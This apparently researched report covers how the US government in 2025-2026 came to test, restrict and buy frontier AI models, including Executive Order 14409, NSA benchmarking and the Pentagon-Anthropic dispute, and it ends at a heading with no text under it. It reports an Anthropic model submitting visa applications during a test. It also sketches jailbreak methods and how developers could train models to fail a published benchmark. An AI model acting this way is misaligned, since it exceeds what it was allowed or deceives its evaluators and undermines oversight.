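# Government control over which AI models are released and bought

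## How governments came to decide which AI models are released and bought

A government can affect an AI model by passing a law about it, buying it, testing it, or stopping its release. The United States has the most capable models, and in January 2025 its new administration set out to interfere with them as little as possible. By December 2026 the administration's officials were examining new models before the public could use them. They had also forced one company, Anthropic, to withdraw two products temporarily, and had shut it out of part of the military market. Congress passed no general AI law in that time, and the officials used powers they already had. Much of the argument about their conduct is about whether those powers suit the purpose.

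### What a frontier model is and how customers reach one

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, counts a model as frontier only while it matches or beats the best of its day. The think tank puts OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind clearly in front. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also building such models, as are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

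A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The leading American companies mostly keep their models' weights on servers they control. Customers send questions through a website or a programming interface, and the company's machines run the model and return the answers. Because customers never hold the model itself, anyone who can give orders to the company can cut off every user at once.

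The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, so anyone can copy them and no later order can recall the copies. One reason the White House gave for wanting such models, in its AI plan of July 2025 (reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025)), is that many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside vendor. Using a closed model on a classified military network falls between publishing the model and keeping it on the vendor's servers, because a copy has to run inside the network.

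Developers limit the use of a closed model through contracts and technical safeguards. The usage policy is a contract that can forbid uses the law permits. Anthropic, for instance, would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. For technical safeguards, developers train the model to refuse certain requests and filter its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak gets past these safeguards, often by wording alone. For example, a user who is refused attack code might present the request as a classroom exercise or split it into harmless-looking parts. Safeguards also let a company sell one underlying model in more than one form. According to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute in New York, Anthropic's Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of its more restricted Mythos 5. The safety of a public release therefore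 depends partly on how well the safeguards work.

### Rule-maker, customer, tester, gatekeeper

A government acts as a rule-maker when it sets duties for every developer of a certain kind, including those that have no dealings with it. A Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" is an example. Federal rules of this kind normally require an act of Congress, because US agencies may regulate only where a statute lets them, and courts expect clear wording before an agency claims a power of great economic importance. A president can sometimes stretch an old statute to justify a new general rule, as Joe Biden did in 2023, but the next president can revoke the rule by signing an order.

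The government does not need a statute to choose which AI models it buys. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only those large language models (the kind behind chatbots) that follow "unbiased AI principles" of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, as the law firm McDermott recounts in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Developers could ignore the principles and still sell to other customers. Procurement statutes that Congress had passed years earlier also let agencies exclude a supplier whose products could endanger national security systems, and the Pentagon used those statutes against Anthropic.

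Governments can test AI models before release through voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. During the Biden years, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement laboratory of the US Commerce Department, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. No law required either company to sign. But the agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for telling the public what the tests found, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office within NIST, is now responsible for this work.

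A gatekeeper needs legal power to stop a company from doing what it wants, but that power may already exist. Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a technology goes abroad or reaches a foreign person, and the department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed such a letter to Anthropic in June 2026, without a vote in Congress or public consultation.

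A company can usually tell which role a government is playing by what it would lose by refusing. If it rejects a customer's terms, it loses that customer. If it declines a voluntary test, it officially loses nothing. If it defies a gatekeeper, it breaks the law. These roles are harder to separate in practice because one government plays several of them at once. A developer may agree to a "voluntary" test because the tester's colleagues are also its customers, or because it has just seen a competitor lose a product.

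### The light touch of 2025

Trump inherited a rule that required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. Biden had imposed it in an executive order of October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute on industrial supply. Developers had to disclose what they were training, how they protected it, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get a model to do harm. Those results had to cover risks including help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

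Those reporting duties gave officials no power to block a model's release. A company could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day. The threshold was also public, and a developer could easily check whether a model met it, since it knows roughly how much computing it has used.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. It was one of 78 measures he revoked together in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), whose preamble does not mention AI. A separate order three days later directed agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The White House wrote in its July 2025 Action Plan, reproduced by AGORA, that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and that the choice between an open and a closed release was "fundamentally up to the developer".

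However, the same plan kept two of the government's four roles, those of buyer and tester. It recommended that the government contract only with developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias", and that CAISI work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The light-touch policy of 2025 thus opposed general rules but left the government a fair amount of room in both roles. Critics who later described a complete reversal overlook this, though nothing in the plan suggested that officials would take an American model off the market.

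State governments were still writing their own AI rules, and Trump moved against those in December 2025 with the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it federal policy to seek a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Trump set up a task force of federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones within 90 days. States on that list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety and state governments' own purchases.

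An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the law firm Morrison Foerster doubted that this one would have much effect. The Senate had soundly rejected a moratorium on state AI laws a few months before. Conditions on federal funding must relate to the funding's purpose and must not coerce states. The Supreme Court had allowed Congress to tie 5% of a state's highway funds to its drinking age, but it rejected a threat to all of a state's Medicaid funding. The firm advised AI companies to keep complying with state law in the meantime.

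At the end of 2025, no general federal rule required developers to show the government a model before selling it, and the administration was trying to stop states from making their own rules.

### January to December 2026

- January: The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over which military uses of Claude the company could forbid.
- February: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems.
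- March: The White House issued a national policy framework with recommendations to Congress on AI.
- March to August: A federal court in California ruled against the government's treatment of Anthropic in March and again in August, while in April an appeals court in Washington left a parallel designation under another statute in force.
- April: Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a new level of skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.
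- May: Google, Microsoft and other large companies agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.
- 21 May: Trump put off signing a broad order on AI, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.
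- 2 June: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which invites developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.
- 5 June: In a memorandum, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.
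- 12 June: The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both until 1 July.
- 17 June: Heads of AI companies talked with Trump at the G7 summit in Évian, France, about a global forum for AI standards.
- 26 June: OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.
- 8 July: The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release.
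- Early August: Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework that the June order called for, and declined to publish it.
- September: The Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.
- Late September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.
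- Mid-October: A White House AI task force adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.
- 3 December: The task force and the companies agreed deadlines for the pledge, with outside auditors due by 31 December and control standards and board reviews to follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

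Even the December deadlines are part of an accord that Semafor called "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Midway through the year, *Trump's shadow AI policy* (Axios, 2026) had described the overall policy as a set of company-by-company interventions with few published standards.

No single agency was in charge either. Axios, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross was too slow. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two architects of the earlier hands-off approach, had stepped back or were about to leave. Their departure may explain some of the change, but Mythos probably explains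 more. The Center for American Progress traces the June order directly to the April announcement. The administration had planned to study cyber risks with developers, and it suddenly faced a model that posed those risks.

### The positions and who holds them

Supporters of testing models before release base their case on those cyber capabilities. Policy researchers such as Rosen and O'Brien do so in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A separate dispute, between the Pentagon and Anthropic as parties to a contract, concerns a model the government has already bought. The Pentagon holds that only the law should limit how the military uses a product it pays for, while Anthropic holds that a supplier may refuse to support a few uses even if they are legal.

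The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues against release controls because once a company's revenue depends on White House approval, officials can ask for concessions on what its models may say. The risk-analysis firm RANE is more concerned that Chinese developers could gain customers while American companies wait to release their models. OpenAI complied in June but said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

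The Center for American Progress also fears abuse but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It wants Congress to write the rules for frontier models, and perhaps to give the president temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), published in the legal journal Just Security, makes a related criticism of broad executive discretion that bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

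Governments outside the United States worry about depending on American models, because they have no say in whether Washington restricts the models their hospitals and ministries run on. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) examines how the American measures affect other countries' access and their "AI sovereignty", meaning a country's control over the AI it relies on. Sovereignty was also a recurring topic at the G7 summit in June, though Axios observed that the leaders there knew they could not get by on homegrown models alone.

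## The case for testing powerful models before release

Almost every large computer program contains flaws that nobody has found yet. Finding one and writing code to exploit it has usually been slow work for skilled people, which has protected a lot of badly maintained software. A model that can do both on its own removes much of that protection, because anyone with access can run many copies against many programs at once.

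Security officials in Washington argue for early testing because of this change. If attackers and defenders get such a model on the same day, the attackers have the easier job because they need only one flaw that works, while a defender has to write a repair and install it on every affected machine. If software makers, banks and hospitals get the model a few weeks earlier, they can patch some flaws before anyone else looks for them. The House Republican Policy Committee describes the aim of Trump's June order as an "early look" at powerful models. The companies make a similar argument. In an August letter covered in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the signatories called the period a "defenders' window" and predicted more numerous and more complicated attacks within months.

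The officials also base their case on information that only a government has. A developer can test whether its model breaks into a practice network, but it is much less likely to know which flaws foreign intelligence services already know about, or which weaknesses in military systems remain unfixed, because governments classify that information. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks, sees more of it than anyone else. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the best models.

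Safety advocates such as Rosen and O'Brien agree. The Congressional Research Service compares frontier models to sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics, which have both civilian and military uses and which governments have long wanted to examine early. It thinks reviewing models before release could reveal weaknesses and ways to misuse them sooner. It also says the review could fail if large developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the time allowed was too short to find much. Federal systems would also hold sensitive details about many models, which would make those systems attractive to thieves.

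This kind of head start is also temporary. In June 2026, allied intelligence agencies warned in a joint statement that "the timeline is not years, it is months," as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. If one developer holds a model back for a month but a competitor releases a similar one after two weeks, defenders gain only two weeks. The argument is therefore strongest if testing covers every serious developer, which a voluntary programme cannot guarantee.

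### How Mythos changed minds

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and the company feared that outsiders would use the model to exploit undiscovered flaws. It gave access to a small group of partners, including large technology companies and banks, and had added another 150 organisations by 2 June (Fortune, 2026).

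Anthropic was giving up sales of its most capable product, which made its warning harder to dismiss than a forecast. Limiting access may also have served as advertising, but the government could check the company's claims itself. By late April, the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, had access to the model, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

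The White House was still negotiating for wider access to the model, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for protecting civilian federal networks, had none. OpenAI was meanwhile offering its own GPT-5.4-Cyber to federal, state and foreign government offices. Who got access probably mattered as much as the model's abilities, because a private company had decided which banks could prepare for a new kind of attack while CISA, whose job is to prepare everyone else, was waiting for an answer about access.

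The Washington Examiner reported in May that Mythos had alarmed Trump's technology advisers. By then White House officials were planning voluntary testing with a large role for the NSA, according to people familiar with the plan cited in Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The 2025 Action Plan had already recommended testing frontier models for security risks. Because of Mythos, officials decided that occasional evaluations by a small standards office were not enough, and that the government should have some say in who gets a dangerous model first.

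Other developers soon began withholding models, or parts of them, as well. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company planned a broad release but limited the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

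Trump signed the order on 2 June. Section 3 covers frontier models, and a developer that takes part goes through roughly these steps.

1. Officials measure the model against a classified benchmark, a set of tests of its "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop it.
2. They compare the result with a threshold, which they also set and do not publish.
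3. The NSA director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others at the Pentagon. A developer may ask for this decision while the model is still in development.
4. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
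5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The new order classifies a model as a covered frontier model based only on its hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. The threshold is unpublished, unlike the one in Biden's reporting rule, and the order gives no other definition of the category. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify.

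Under step 4, a developer can give the government access to a model 30 days before its chosen partners get it. Many summaries wrongly describe this as a 30-day review before public release. For example, a developer that plans to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 October could let the government in from 1 September. The banks would then have the model for as long as the developer wanted, and the public might get it in November or never. The order doesn't set a time for public release. Defenders can therefore have a head start of much more than 30 days, because the partners' period is added to the government's. It is unclear how the framework would apply to a developer that skipped the partners and sold to everyone at once.

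Section 2 of the same order is meant to turn early access into repairs. In it, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and infrastructure operators. Its staff are supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm reported flaws, and decide which patches go out first. CISA must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A small hospital has little use for a list of flaws if it has nobody to fix them, so section 2 may matter more to the head-start argument than the 30 days do. The clearinghouse's funding is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its 2027 budget.

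In the White House text, Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section may be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The disclaimer only denies officials a new power under that section, and a later clause preserves the powers they already hold under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to restrict two Anthropic models. The order also gives nobody a right to sue if officials ignore its terms.

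### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign a stricter version of the order on 21 May, at an Oval Office ceremony with technology executives, but he called it off hours beforehand. Politico published the draft the next day, according to PPC Land. It would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR.

The loudest public objection was that a review would slow American companies in their race with China. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, thinks a narrower worry was more revealing, that a voluntary review might in practice become a licence. The signed version kept the disclaimer and cut the window to 30 days. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the cut a minor win for the industry but said the text otherwise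 seemed "substantially the same as the earlier drafts". In Cooksey's view, David Sacks, who had objected to the draft, got a shorter delay but lost the larger dispute.

The supporters of testing gave up two thirds of the government's time with the model, a real loss if the purpose is to find and fix flaws. They kept the NSA's role, the classified benchmark and the joint choice of partners. None of the main developers objected publicly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each welcomed the order, and OpenAI promised within days to give early access. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, added that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". Tillipman points out that the companies expected to help write the framework's terms, and that a working voluntary system was their best argument against a compulsory one. They also had government contracts to consider.

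### From CAISI to the NSA

By May 2026, the government had been testing frontier models for almost two years under agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them, and that it had renegotiated the older agreements to fit Trump's AI policy. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reported that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. CAISI was not blocking any releases. Its director, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding what frontier AI means for national security.

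Less than a month later, the order gave the deciding judgment to the NSA. CAISI's parent body, NIST, has a consulting role in designing the benchmark and the framework, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about a designation. Tillipman notes that, a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings while they put the order into effect. The testing continued internally. Senator Ted Budd addressed the reports in his *CAISI Letter* (2026).

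The argument for the move is reasonable. The order concerns hacking, the NSA knows more about hacking than NIST does, and the intelligence on foreign attackers is secret. CAISI is also short of money and lacks a statutory basis. Tillipman accepts most of this but still considers the arrangement a mistake, because the agency that best understands a threat may be badly suited to running a standard that companies' sales depend on. She would keep the standard at CAISI and have the NSA contribute classified details in a confidential annex.

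A further difficulty is that the NSA attacks networks as well as defending them. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites current and former officials who told the New York Times in August that the agency was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, and to see how well it found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An undisclosed flaw is useful to an agency that breaks into foreign systems, but only until everyone has patched it. Section 3 does not require the NSA to pass on the flaws it finds using a developer's model. The clearinghouse, which the NSA helped to form, should encourage disclosure, but outsiders cannot see which flaws reach it.

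### Should the test be secret?

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected to the order as soon as it came out. "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all," he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). A company can refuse to hand over its model, but the NSA can still apply the label through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Ropes & Gray adds that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually does when federal agencies set standards.

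Koopman's point is strongest for models already on sale, which the NSA can test as any other customer can. The agency would find it much harder to benchmark an unreleased model that its developer has not shared.

Supporters of secrecy reply that a published test would soon be worthless. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train a model to refuse or fail them, so that it scored below the threshold but kept its general hacking ability. A realistic benchmark may also contain working attack methods and descriptions of the situations officials fear most, and publishing those would help attackers directly. Tillipman, a critic of the order, agrees that developers would game a test "almost immediately" if they could see its prompts and scoring rules.

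The risk that developers will game the test is a good reason to hide the questions. It is a much weaker reason to hide which kinds of ability the test covers, or to deny a developer an explanation or an appeal. Exam boards publish a syllabus and hear appeals without releasing next year's paper. Tillipman proposes something similar, with a public method, accredited outside assessors who test models under common rules, and secret annexes for the threat details. Whether to publish the score that triggers a designation is harder to decide, since a developer who knew it could aim just below it. But preventing gaming doesn't require a standard that nobody can contest, because people with security clearances could hear appeals.

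### The August framework and the wish for all the models

The administration completed the voluntary framework at the start of August, according to Reuters reporting in PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026). It did not publish the framework. The gaming argument does not apply to the decision to withhold it, since a framework of this kind mainly sets out who hands over what, under which protections, and for how long. The Center for American Progress notes that several senators wrote to ask about it.

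The White House told the main developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. On the same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a cybersecurity conference that open source was a "vital" part of American AI and that the administration wanted the whole world to adopt American versions, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The text of the June order did not require the exclusion.

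The exclusion of open-weight models is hard to reconcile with the security case. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw it if someone discovers a dangerous ability after release. Testing an open-weight model can only make a difference before release. The exclusion does less harm while the best open models are weaker than the best closed ones. But open models will presumably at some point gain a capability that officials consider too dangerous for immediate release, and the programme makes no provision for this.

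The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry event in August, "We want access to all the models." He named no companies and did not say whether any had shared an unreleased system. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or using it to test the security of classified networks. Outsiders can't easily distinguish the agency's interest in examining models for danger from its interest in using them for its own work.

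VandeHei reported in December that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei named none of them, and the public record covers only the two Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If there were others, the programme was stricter in practice than the order's disclaimer suggests.

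### The September accord

On 29 September six leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. They promised controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's supporters called it "morally binding" and left room for later federal legislation, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

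The accord deals with a different danger from the one in the June order. The NSA's benchmark measures what a person could do with a model's hacking skills, while the companies' controls address what a model might do without being asked. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

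Within two weeks, officials had the example of an Anthropic model that, according to a State Department spokesman, submitted visa applications during a test. The administration's new AI task force responded by telling companies to report any rogue behaviour and fix it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Testing before release might not help with such incidents, since this one happened during a test.

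The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, agreed on the following dates with the six companies.

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
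| 31 January 2027 | Minimum company standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | A planned compliance review by an independent committee of the board |

These are mostly deadlines for starting. A company meets the second one by hiring an auditor, and Stan observes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The board meeting is only a goal. For someone who wants dangerous models caught before release, the accord adds outside auditors inside the companies, which the June order lacks, but those auditors can't delay a model's release.

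### The cryptography request

The most serious test of the officials' argument came from two findings that Anthropic had published in July about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Its researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected systems in use.

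The later discoveries stayed private. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that might break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results.

On 3 December the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause but could not establish whether all the companies had complied. The NSA disputed these accounts on 8 December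 (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

The two companies published a joint statement on 5 December through Anthropic (2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They announced no pause, and wrote that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

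Both sides wanted to give defenders time, but they drew different conclusions. An agency that fears theft has reason to want less research, because a weakness that nobody has worked out cannot leak. The companies answer that anyone can find the mathematics, and that a pause would only delay the people who report what they find. Which side is right depends largely on how close foreign laboratories are, and the public has no good evidence about that.

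The early warning had some effect. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that on 2 December the NSA, citing what the companies had told it, called for a faster move to post-quantum encryption, and eight large technology companies backed the call. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. But mixed public messages from the government and the industry left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged.

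This is probably the best evidence so far that testing unreleased models can give defenders more time. It is weaker evidence for the NSA's role, because the companies ran the tests themselves and reported the results without any designation or 30-day review. In his response to their statement, Clayton appealed to the promises they had made in the September accord. The June order would have helped him little because it has no provision for pausing research.

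## Who sets the limits on a model the government has bought

An agency that has tested and bought a model must still agree with the supplier on what it may use the model for. This question gets little thought with most software. Microsoft, for example, has little reason to limit which letters the Army writes in Word. But a single frontier model can summarise a budget, sift a million phone records or help to pick a target, and the company that trained it usually knows best where it fails.

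The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over two clauses in an agreement of this kind. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. The Pentagon's security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top secret work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser rules than ordinary customers. By January 2026 they could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a human.

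Anthropic had no practical way to enforce those two limits. It could not see the military's prompts, so it would probably never have known if an officer had broken the rules. It also could not change or shut down a copy of Claude running on military systems.

### The Pentagon's case

Voters can remove the president, who appoints the defense secretary. Congress funds the Pentagon and can investigate it, but nobody outside Anthropic gets a vote on the company's usage policy. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote in February that officials would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

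This argument works even if Anthropic's limits are good ones. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Pentagon officials say they don't want to do either of the things the company forbade. They object to the supplier having the final say. A department that accepts a sensible limit from one company has a weaker reason to refuse a foolish one from the next, and a commander who uses four companies' models could have to follow four different sets of rules.

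The Pentagon also holds that existing law already sets the necessary limits. Officials consider mass surveillance of Americans illegal, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Pentagon's own policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks Anthropic's demands essentially matched existing law, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*. The Pentagon doesn't need a contract clause that only repeats the law, and a clause that goes further means a private company is writing rules for the armed forces.

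Limits on use can be hard to apply in borderline cases. It may be unclear how many Americans must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass", or whether a drone is autonomous if a human approved its list of targets an hour earlier. A crew under fire doesn't have the weeks that lawyers can spend on such questions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had explained at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception. An officer facing incoming missiles would see that call as a veto, though Anthropic may well have thought of it as a concession. The judge found no evidence that the company had otherwise sought a part in operational decisions.

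### Anthropic's case

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He also wrote that today's models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". This is a claim about the product, like a helicopter engine maker's warning to an air force not to fly above a certain height.

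Amodei did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He called partly autonomous ones, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracies, and thought fully autonomous ones might be critical too. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but it did not accept.

A sceptic could answer that unreliability calls for a warning and a lot of testing, and that the Pentagon has long experience of testing weapons. An aircraft engine maker can print the safe height in the manual, but it normally can't ground the fleet. Anthropic replies that it will not knowingly supply a product that endangers soldiers and civilians, whatever warnings come with it. Neither side seems to have argued that Claude was ready. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei in February.

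On surveillance, Anthropic's complaint was about the law. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American officials can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations from commercial sources without a warrant. This used to matter less because somebody had to read the records. A model can combine millions of scattered facts, each dull on its own, into a picture of each person's life. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic's argument in court and described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

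The case for the weapons limit therefore weakens as models improve, and Shoker points out that Amodei left open the possibility of dropping it. Better models strengthen the case for the surveillance limit, because they extract more information from the same records.

Anthropic's last argument was that an unhappy customer can use another supplier. "The Department may choose its contractors," its lawyers wrote in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), adding that the company had never challenged this. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. But until February Claude had been the only model available on the military's classified systems, and defense officials admitted that replacing it would be very difficult, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). By the end of April three competitors had signed contracts for classified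 work, and each contract made Anthropic's limits less of an obstacle to what the Pentagon might want to do.

### The January memorandum

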